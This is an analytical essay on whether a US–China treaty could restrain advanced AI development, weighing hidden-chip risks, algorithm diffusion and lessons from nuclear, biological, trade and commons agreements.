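The estimate of hidden chips is uncertain, and *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have substantial doubts. In the discussion below it, a reader quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. Even a share this small could support a large project, since the median estimate in that discussion equals about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them.

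Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow while holding back algorithms. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, each country could turn an enormous stock of chips to capability research at once. Gan's model supports this objection, because in it growing computing power shortens the window.

The project replies that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. If a treaty froze the number of chips but allowed better algorithms, a secret project could copy the algorithms and do more each year with the chips it had. If the treaty instead restricted algorithms and let the declared stock of chips grow, the secret project would fall further behind. However, a limit on chips gives more protection than a limit on algorithms if the agreement openly collapses or a government takes over its declared data centres, while a limit on algorithms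 is better protection against a small project that inspectors never find.

### How many have to agree?

Suppose each party to an agreement has a 2 per cent chance of defecting in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each party and each year:

| Number of parties | All hold back for one year | All hold back for five years |
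|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 82% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 10 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.6% |

For an agreement among fifty parties to be as reliable as one among three, each party's yearly chance of defecting would have to be about 0.12 per cent. These figures are probably too pessimistic about large groups in one respect, because they count any defection as the end of the agreement. The others could ignore a defector that lacked the chips to do anything dangerous, and stop one that they discovered in time. The parties' decisions are also connected, since one government's defection may provoke the rest to defect, and a good inspectorate makes all of them more reliable.

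A large group can fail even if nobody in it is selfish. Several laboratories might all want what is best for the world but disagree about whether a new system is safe enough to release. If any of them can release it alone, the most optimistic laboratory decides for all of them, and in a large group its judgement is likely to be mistaken. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse*.

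If the true value of releasing the system is −1, and each laboratory's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1, a single laboratory has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release would do good. The chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake rises to 40 per cent with three laboratories, 82 per cent with ten, and almost 100 per cent with fifty.

The curse needs a different remedy from the prisoner's dilemma. Penalties deter a laboratory that wants to gain at the others' expense, but a laboratory subject to the curse believes that its actions benefit everyone. The laboratories could reduce the risk by comparing their evidence and agreeing to be bound by a joint decision. If three of them decided by majority vote, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 40 to about 7 per cent.

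A rule that gives everyone a veto has the opposite problem. If three governments all had to approve the end of a pause, and the true value of ending it were 1, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them would wrongly refuse. Plan A needs the United States and China to raise their shared limit together, so it could have this problem, though a mistaken veto is less likely with two parties than with fifty.

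For now, the number of governments that matter may be very small. Astral Codex Ten argues that no country except the United States and China can do much with AI, so Plan A's invitation to the others is mainly a courtesy. This will last only while building the most powerful AI requires resources that few others can get.

### What spreads, and what a treaty could slow

Chips are the easiest of those resources to control. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few manufacturers can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the American and Chinese governments could easily control the supply by ordering these firms to sell only to licensed customers and sending auditors to check. This is too confident, because American export controls also rely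 on there being so few suppliers, and Chinese firms have found ways round them. But a treaty would give Beijing a reason to help with enforcement, which it has not had under the export controls.

The copying of ideas is harder to prevent. Gan uses a forecast from the AI Futures Project that a follower would be four to eight months behind the leader, and calculates that 58 to 94 per cent of the follower's progress would come from diffusion. Better security could slow diffusion. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Neither change delays the follower much at the start of a pause, but slower growth in research capacity matters more as the pause goes on, because its effect builds up.

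Publishing a model's weights is an extreme form of diffusion. A treaty could forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a set level of capability, but it couldn't recall weights already published, so it has to take effect before anyone publishes a dangerous model.

Algorithmic progress sets the longest of these time limits. Suppose a dangerous training run needs all of a country's AI chips today. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, 1.5 per cent of those chips will be enough in about six years. If they halve it every two years, it will take about twelve. So the AI Futures Project's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade probably depends on the treaty also slowing algorithmic progress.

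People disagree about how far a treaty could control algorithmic progress. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan attributes about 90 per cent of that progress to large amounts of computing power. If that is right, auditing data centres would control most of it. Another commenter expects researchers to find a far more efficient method that runs on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict what researchers may teach and publish, as they do with nuclear weapons. Under this proposal, Chinese officials would work inside American laboratories, and Americans inside Chinese ones.

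A third commenter points out that under this proposal, if researchers discovered such a method, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. Restrictions on publication would keep it from everyone else but would make it harder to hold the two main parties to their agreement. A member of the project adds that limits on speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe.

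A treaty can address both problems at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes one that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training, while leaving people free to use today's safe AI. Governments would have to give up more for this than for a limit on chips or algorithms alone, and monitoring research would still be its weakest part. In the same discussion of Plan A, a commenter who prefers to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years on its own. That is a guess, but it suggests that what an agreement limits could affect how long it lasts more than any improvement in inspections would.

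The date on which a deal is signed also matters. In the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the project argues that a deal may be more achievable later, because AI will have larger effects and governments will be readier to take drastic steps. The same person warns that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to speed up its own development. Plan A starts one year before AI can automate coding, and the project member thinks an earlier start would be safer still. Political will may therefore grow while the time in which an agreement could work runs out, and governments could become willing to sign only when they can no longer keep an agreement.

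## Which past agreements overcame a structural barrier?

Rival governments have limited dangerous technologies before, and some of the limits lasted for decades. An agreement shows that rivals can overcome a structural barrier only if it meets three conditions:

- Beforehand, the parties had a reason to race, or no way to check each other, that new leaders would have inherited.
- The agreement had depth, meaning that the parties behaved differently from how they would have behaved without it.
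- The change lasted through a period when at least one party had both a motive and an opportunity to cheat.

Many treaties did not overcome a structural barrier. In 1971, for example, the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, where neither had serious plans to put them. It also matters whether the parties removed the barrier or avoided it. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban avoided their dispute over inspectors by leaving out underground tests, and the superpowers then carried out more than a thousand of them.

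### The arms control paradox

Colin Gray's argument in *House of Cards* (1992) implies that no agreement between real enemies will ever meet all three conditions. As Payne explains in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), Gray argued that countries arm because they have a political quarrel, and that while it lasts they won't give up weapons that might help them win it. Once it ends, they need fewer weapons anyway, so an agreement adds little. Gray called this the arms control paradox and concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". A milder version, quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022), is that arms control "works best when least needed", which leaves room for agreements that work imperfectly between enemies.

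Cold War history gives the paradox some support. Payne points out that the United States tried for years to steer Soviet nuclear forces in a safer direction and mostly failed until relations improved with the collapse of the Soviet Union. Such efforts failed again when hostility returned.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that Payne co-founded, has revived the argument. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that "meaningful arms control" with Russia and China is impossible because both want to replace the United States as the leading power and are building up their militaries to that end. He adds that this will remain so for as long as they see the United States as the main obstacle to their ambitions. His claim is therefore about current conditions, and more about what the two governments want than about the structure they are in. A different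 Russian or Chinese government might have other aims, although nobody can count on such a change.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) reviews a century of agreements and concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control as it has usually practised it. Dodge argues that Washington wrongly expects other countries to match its restraint, and that it keeps its promises to the letter while authoritarian rivals ignore theirs when they become inconvenient. For example, the United States stopped nuclear testing in the 1990s and has kept to the terms of a test ban that its Senate rejected. She says it has since lost much of its skill in making warheads.

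If that is right, arms control is not "unimportant", because it changed American behaviour a great deal. Dodge's real complaint is that the burden is uneven, which is as much an argument for better enforcement as for abandoning arms control. She herself recommends that Congress make each administration say in advance how it will respond to violations, and that a team of critics advise every negotiation.

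Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that states have signed agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good. States can agree without trusting each other if they see that both would gain. Cheating doesn't always prevent later agreements either. The Soviet Union broke two arms treaties in the late 1970s and early 1980s, yet in 1987, before it had corrected those violations, it agreed with the United States to ban intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, argues that arms restraint and political relations reinforce each other, so it is a mistake to wait for good relations before pursuing restraint.

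The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the main evidence both for and against the view that rivals need good relations to reach an agreement. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks in 1983, and when the treaty was signed the superpowers still aimed tens of thousands of warheads at each other. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev had spent two years seeking better relations with the West. The case suggests that rivals can reach an agreement without good relations, though improving relations may help.

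Enemies can be too hostile to trust each other and still share a fear. Gray's paradox leaves out this possibility because it treats a country's need for an agreement and its willingness to make one as opposites. Whether the paradox applies to AI depends on the danger. It fits a government that wants AI in order to dominate its rival, since an agreement would require that government to give up what it needs to win. But even bitter rivals could want to prevent an AI from escaping human control, since that wouldn't serve anyone's political aims.

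Amy J. Nelson has proposed a newer paradox, caused by uncertainty instead of hostility. In Nelson's account, fast-moving technology and a growing number of actors make agreements both more urgent and nearly impossible to reach. AI fits this version at least as well as Gray's, but more knowledge can reduce uncertainty even if the parties remain hostile.

### Why good compliance proves little

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without any threat of punishment. In the 1990s several scholars of international law concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They thought that most violations come from vague wording, lack of money or unexpected events, and that the parties can settle them by talking.

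Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use a story about school orchestras to show that governments may comply with treaties because they chose ones that were easy to keep. A school board member who suspects that rehearsals waste money counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. One district has cut its rehearsals by 75 per cent, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose what they attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect somebody to break.

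A simple model shows why deeper agreements, which require larger changes in behaviour, need more enforcement. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain if both cut tariffs, but either would gain more by cheating while the other complied. If they agree to a cut of 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. By the same logic, if AI developers kept to a limit slightly below what they had planned anyway, that would be very weak evidence that they would keep to a pause.

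Trade agreements fit the model. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments made deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation almost automatically. Downs and colleagues find much less depth in most arms control and environmental treaties. They doubt that even the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals required much that polluters weren't already prepared to do.

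An especially useful example for AI is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anybody was watching, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then changed the rule and required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive, but inspectors could see in port whether a ship had them. Port authorities could detain a ship that didn't, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though governments were no better at monitoring the open sea, because the new rule covered something they could check and carried a substantial penalty. A limit on chips or data centres would similarly apply to something inspectors could check.

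Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more to produce cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They concentrate on enforcement because policymakers know how to change it.

A related problem is that countries that join a treaty may differ from those that stay out. Beth Simmons had already found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein accounted for the conditions that led countries to accept the rule, and most of the apparent effect disappeared. She concluded that the rule had mainly screened out countries unwilling to comply and had done little to constrain those that accepted it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied with a different statistical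 method, which compared similar countries that had and had not accepted the rule, and still found an effect.

Screening alone can make an ineffective treaty look effective. Suppose 50 countries would behave well without a treaty and 50 would not. If 45 of the well-behaved countries and 5 of the others sign, 90 per cent of members will behave well, compared with 10 per cent of non-members, even though the treaty has changed no country's behaviour.

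Even if a treaty only screens out governments that would cheat, without changing how any government behaves, it can still give rivals in a stag hunt some of the assurance they need. If signing is easy for a government that means to comply and hard for one that means to cheat, a signature is evidence that the government will comply. Signing a treaty that admits inspectors is evidence of this kind, but signing a declaration of principles isn't, because a government that means to cheat can sign one just as easily.

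### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, these covered 53 treaties.

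Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* reports no measurable progress from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping or security. Of the four design features the team compared, only enforcement had the potential to make treaties more effective.

The finding about enforcement supports Downs and colleagues, but less strongly than it first appears. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Since nine of the eleven enforced treaties were in trade and finance, where treaties worked, it is hard to tell whether they worked because of enforcement or because trade is different. Countries that trade can easily punish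 each other by raising tariffs, and they may agree to enforcement because they expect to keep the rules.

The review is even less informative about AI. None of the security treaties it covers had an enforcement mechanism, so it can't show what effect an enforced one would have. Statistical studies also work best when there are many countries to compare, but the agreements most like a deal on AI had only two important parties and have to be studied individually.

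### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic energy activities and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its roughly nine atomic bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying the bombs first and setting up the controls afterward.

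This was a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme first, while the United States kept a monopoly it might never surrender. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to disarm first, in return for controls that did not exist yet. Even if both sides had acted at the same time, American scientists would have known how to make a bomb while Soviet scientists were still learning. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

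Stalin may be partly to blame, because he ordered a crash programme in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer. But a different Soviet leader would have faced the same American monopoly. The aim of abolishing the bomb altogether made the barrier higher, because cheating gives the greatest advantage when nobody else is armed, and a country that had hidden ten bombs would have had a monopoly.

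An agreement on AI would share some of these difficulties. The leading country couldn't hand over or unlearn what its researchers know, and a secret project might gain an enormous advantage under a strict ban. But China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because its developers already build advanced models and are probably only months behind the Americans. If either country pulled far ahead, the argument over who should move first would become much more like the one between Baruch and Gromyko.

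### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Much of the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may come from countries that never wanted a bomb. Argentina and Brazil are more informative, because each had reason to fear that the other would get one first. Both had military governments and secret programmes to enrich uranium. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Both joined the treaty later in the decade, after they had dealt with their suspicions of each other. Civilians had replaced the generals by 1991 and relations were warmer, as Gray could point out, but the two countries had begun to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980, while the generals were still in power.

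The treaty has also survived serious strain. Egel and Vaynman note that North Korea's withdrawal did not lead many other countries to seek the bomb, and that no member left the treaty when the UN Security Council sanctioned Iran for non-compliance. Downs and colleagues thought in 1996 that the treaty was weakening because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper. Since then, only North Korea has clearly become a new nuclear power, since Pakistan could already build a bomb in 1996.

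Pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. The treaty demands a great deal from countries without nuclear weapons and very little from the five it recognises as having them. When it opened for signature in 1968, the two superpowers were still adding to their own arsenals, but both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and each had influence over its allies. The treaty thus avoided the problem of anarchy, the lack of any authority above states to enforce agreements, without solving it for the superpowers themselves.

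The United States and China could treat developers in other countries the same way, for instance by refusing to sell chips to anyone who won't accept inspections. The precedent suggests that they could do this even while racing each other, but it isn't evidence that they could stop racing.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The barrier was that compliance is hard to check, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons. The negotiators agreed to the ban without removing this barrier or finding a way round it.

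The Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. It did not restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then greatly expanded its programme. The secret work used a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover and eventually occupied tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. When the United States asked about the outbreak the following year, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

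Pasechnik defected about sixteen years after the programme began, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect an AI breakout within months. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had the right to inspect anything and growing germs takes much less space and power than running large computers. It is fairer for research into algorithms, which is also easy to hide.

Suspecting a violation also did little good without a plan for responding. In 1961 Fred Iklé asked what a government would do after it detected a violation. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) calls this the fundamental question about compliance. Between the wars, American officials who knew or suspected that Japan was breaking the naval limits found it politically difficult to respond. After Sverdlovsk, the United States protested and stayed in the convention.

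The United States could accept the Biological Weapons Convention without a way to verify compliance because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The secret Soviet programme was frightening but didn't give Moscow a decisive advantage. A government couldn't count on the same being true of a rival's secret project to build superintelligence, so relying on an AI agreement as weakly enforced as the convention would be far more dangerous.

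### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best example of rivals overcoming a structural barrier. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles looks deep because it eliminated working weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union had been deploying a few years earlier. Downs and colleagues have a general doubt about the depth of agreements from this period, because depth depends on what the parties would have done without an agreement, and the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist. The doubt is stronger for the strategic arms treaty that the two countries signed in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. They had finished destroying the intermediate-range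 missiles before they signed it.

Secrecy had been the main barrier. Soviet leaders feared inspections for military reasons and because openness might make their own citizens question the system. According to Egel and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership began to see its need for secrecy differently in the mid-1980s. If a new leader's change of mind was enough to let inspectors in, that part of the barrier wasn't structural. Other parts were structural, because any pair of leaders would have faced them. For example, inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory had to be sure that no banned missiles were coming out, but the factory also made a permitted missile that looked partly the same. The two sides agreed on equipment that could examine part of a missile inside its container without revealing the rest.

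A total ban on this class of missile made compliance easier to check, because finding even one proved a violation and inspectors didn't have to count them. It was also safer than Baruch's total ban, because both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have changed very little.

The agreement did not begin with much goodwill either. Perkovich describes how Richard Perle, a Reagan administration official, persuaded the president to propose a ban in 1981, when hawkish administrations often had to appear interested in arms control to win money for new weapons. Gorbachev unexpectedly accepted six years later. A government may have to honour an offer it made for show, which is one reason to keep making offers even when a rival seems certain to refuse.

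The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 31 years. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Inspectors had access only to declared sites, so they might have missed the missile even if inspections had continued. The United States withdrew in 2019. President Trump cited the Russian violation and also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build as many of these missiles as it liked.

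Two leading AI powers could copy the clear line between what the treaty banned and what it allowed, and the inspection equipment that revealed only what inspectors needed to know. They would find it harder to ensure that cheating gained as little as it did under the treaty. Their agreement would also become less attractive to both as a third country caught up, a weakness that contributed to the treaty's end.

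### Strategic arms limits

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons in a series of agreements that began in 1972. They asked for very different amounts of restraint:

| Agreement | Main limit | Departure from existing plans |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | A freeze on launchers for land-based long-range missiles | Small: the US was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started |
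| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | A ceiling on launchers and bombers | Small: each side could still add 50 to 70 per cent more warheads |
| START I (1991) | Cuts of about 30 per cent in missiles and bombers and 40 per cent in warheads | Large, though one party was about to collapse |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Moderate |

The early agreements fit Gray's argument that arms control is possible when it requires little, and the later ones fit his argument that deep cuts follow better relations. In 1991 each side also withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, which suggests that better relations can produce cuts on their own. According to Perkovich, the two stockpiles fell from peaks of about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. We can't say how much of this reduction the treaties caused.

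A companion treaty of 1972 is better evidence against Gray. It limited defences against ballistic missiles, which both countries wanted and had begun to build. President Johnson had argued for such a limit in a 1967 letter to the Soviet premier, saying that if America built defences, the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles, and both would spend a fortune without becoming safer. Dodge objects that the Soviet Union still expanded its offensive forces after the treaty. That is a fair criticism of the hope that one limit would lead to others, but both countries did give up nationwide defences for thirty years.

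The treaty also shows that parties can repair a violation. The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the United States detected it and protested for years without leaving the treaty. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. In 2002 the United States withdrew, although Russia was complying, because it wanted defences against countries outside the treaty, such as Iran and North Korea. Concerns about outside countries also contributed to the end of the INF Treaty.

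The barrier to these agreements was lower because satellites let each side count the other's launchers without inspectors, and because the arsenals were so large that cheating was nearly pointless. If a country that may deploy 1,550 warheads hides another ten, it gains less than 1 per cent, and its rival can still destroy it. In the breakout condition, this means the value of winning was so low that even poor inspections were enough.

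Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. By then China was rapidly expanding its arsenal. Trachtenberg takes the Chinese build-up and Russia's record of cheating as proof that neither government wants mutual restraint. Another explanation is that a limit designed for two countries no longer suits three. The United States wants enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, but, as Perkovich points out, either of them would see such a force as a reason to build more.

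Whether AI resembles the strategic arms race depends mainly on how decisive a lead would be. If a country could tolerate its rival being a year ahead, a limit with imperfect monitoring might last as long as the nuclear limits did. But if a small secret lead could grow into domination, the parties would be closer to Baruch's problem, and the long record of nuclear limits would give little reason to expect a limit on AI to last.

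### Is thirty years a success?

A treaty that lasts thirty years and then ends may be a success or a failure, depending on what it was for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes three aims that governments and campaigners often pursue at once. People who want to abolish weapons tend to see a limited treaty as a step towards something larger, so they may count one that ends as a success if the next step has followed. People who want a stable balance usually expect a treaty to be permanent and regard its end as a failure. Those who want to keep dangerous states weak judge it by which side gained more while it lasted.

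An agreement can also be worth having simply because it lowers the risk of disaster while it is in force. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year without a treaty and half that with one. Over thirty years, the treaty reduces the total risk from about 26 to 14 per cent, and that benefit remains whatever happens afterwards.

An AI agreement meant to buy time is also meant to let researchers learn how to make the technology safe before anyone builds it. Its value therefore depends on what they learn and on how the agreement ends. If building superintelligence today carried a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each year of research removed a twentieth of the remaining risk, the risk would be 31 per cent after five years and 9 per cent after thirty.

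If the agreement collapsed after thirty years into a panicked race that doubled the risk, the risk would be 17 per cent, still far below where it started. If it collapsed that way after five years, the risk would be 62 per cent, and the world would have been safer if the parties had gone ahead at the beginning. With these invented numbers, a pause has to last about fourteen years to reduce the risk despite such a collapse, so an orderly ending matters much more for a short pause than for a long one.

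Nuclear treaties are a poor guide to how suddenly an AI agreement might end. When the INF Treaty ended in 2019, Russia had already deployed a banned missile, but the United States still had to build ground launchers for missiles that its navy already used. It first sent those launchers abroad in 2024, to the Philippines. AI developers who kept their chips and unfinished models through a pause could start training again within days.

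The time may also benefit one side more than the other. Dodge complains that the end of American nuclear testing left Russia and China better able to produce new warheads. In an AI pause, the side that kept its promise might lose researchers and experience while the other kept its teams together by working in secret. The parties could reduce this risk by giving those researchers joint work on safety, which would also help ensure that the agreement produced something useful before it ended.

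## Can the parties change the structure that keeps them apart?

The superpowers' missile treaties became possible partly because satellites and inspection equipment changed what each side could see. Rivals can also change their situation on purpose by creating new penalties and rewards. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether people in a collective action problem can do this themselves.

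### Herders, unions and villages

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) begins with two scientists' judgement that the nuclear arms race had no technical solution, meaning one that science could supply without a change in human values. Hardin thought the same was true of population growth, and illustrated it with a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 units of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, or 0.2, and so gains 0.8 by adding the cow. But if all ten herders add one, each gains 1 and bears 2 in damage.

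Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience, because people who respond to them lose ground to people who don't. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. Beryl Crowe objected in 1969 that this remedy needs shared values, a state strong enough to coerce people, and regulators who don't end up serving the industries they regulate. Crowe doubted that even the United States had these, and there is no state above the United States and China.

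The economist Mancur Olson had reached a similar conclusion in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that members of a large group won't contribute to something that benefits them all unless somebody forces them to or offers *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether each member contributes. A trade union, for example, might offer insurance only to its members. Olson made an exception for small groups, and Hardin's pasture shows why. If only two herders share it, each bears half the damage, so a herder who adds a cow loses as much as he gains. The United States and China are also only two parties, and their difficulty comes less from the size of the group than from the possibility that whichever side races might take what the other has, which no herder in Hardin's story can do.

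Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, collected cases of groups that had solved such problems themselves. One is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village whose residents have shared summer pastures for at least five centuries. A rule written in 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines offenders and keeps half the money. Somebody has to count the cows on arrival anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depends on how many it sent. The cattle owners elect officials and share the work of maintaining the paths, usually in proportion to herd size. The villagers have prevented overgrazing, and the land is still productive.

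From cases like this, Ostrom derived eight design principles for groups that manage a shared resource. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested them against 91 later studies, which contained 77 separate cases. They split three of the principles in two, and for each one they counted how many communities had succeeded with and without it:

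| Design principle | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
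| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The pattern is strong, but it doesn't prove that the principles cause success. Cox and colleagues mention a study of 95 Indian forests in which the guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forest was already in trouble. The evidence is weakest for the last principle, which concerns links between separate groups and so matters most for rivals.

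Ostrom's cases show that people can preserve what they share without a government takeover or private property. They are consistent with Hardin's remedy, since Törbel's fines are a form of coercion that the villagers agreed on.

The cases provide much less evidence about rivals with no shared authority. Ostrom limited her study to resources that each lay within one country and had 50 to 15,000 users, and she left out situations where users could greatly harm outsiders. Overuse was rare on the Swiss pastures, but it did occur, for example, on mountains that several villages shared without common rules.

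The principle about penalties also depends on a first offence not being fatal. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a patrolman caught thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed common land. They thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables. The village only required them to make a donation to the school. It could be lenient because stolen poles gave nobody the power to take over the village, but a successful AI breakout might leave nobody able to impose a penalty.

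Newcomers can also undermine an agreement. Fishermen in Mawelle, Sri Lanka, whose beach had room for only two large nets at a time, devised an elaborate rota that shared out the good fishing times fairly, but they could not stop people from buying more nets. By 1971 they owned about 100 nets, when 20 or 30 would have been enough, and the average net was used only seven times that year. National law limited the number of nets, but some of the fishermen persuaded officials not to enforce it. Two AI powers that had agreed how to share the frontier could have the same trouble with new developers.

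Ostrom's later paper, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), weakens the argument that promises are useless in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. It reports that people in experiments who could simply talk to each other took less from a shared resource and earned more together, contrary to the predictions of game theory. Generals and chief executives may be harder to persuade, since they have more to lose by trusting someone.

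### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of governments changing their own payoffs. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each had some reason to leave the cost to others.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries several reasons to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for that kind of help. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

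Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains how the trade restrictions worked. Suppose a country saves 4 by staying out but loses 0.1 in trade for every country that has joined. Staying out gains it 1 when there are 30 members but loses it 1 when there are 50. Once there are more than 40 members, each remaining country does better by joining. The restrictions therefore turned something like a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

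A *minimum-participation clause* helped countries get past the early stage. The treaty would bind nobody until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify without fear of being one of only a few bound by it. Barrett also argues that the threat to outsiders was credible. Members had their own reasons to impose the restrictions, because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty.

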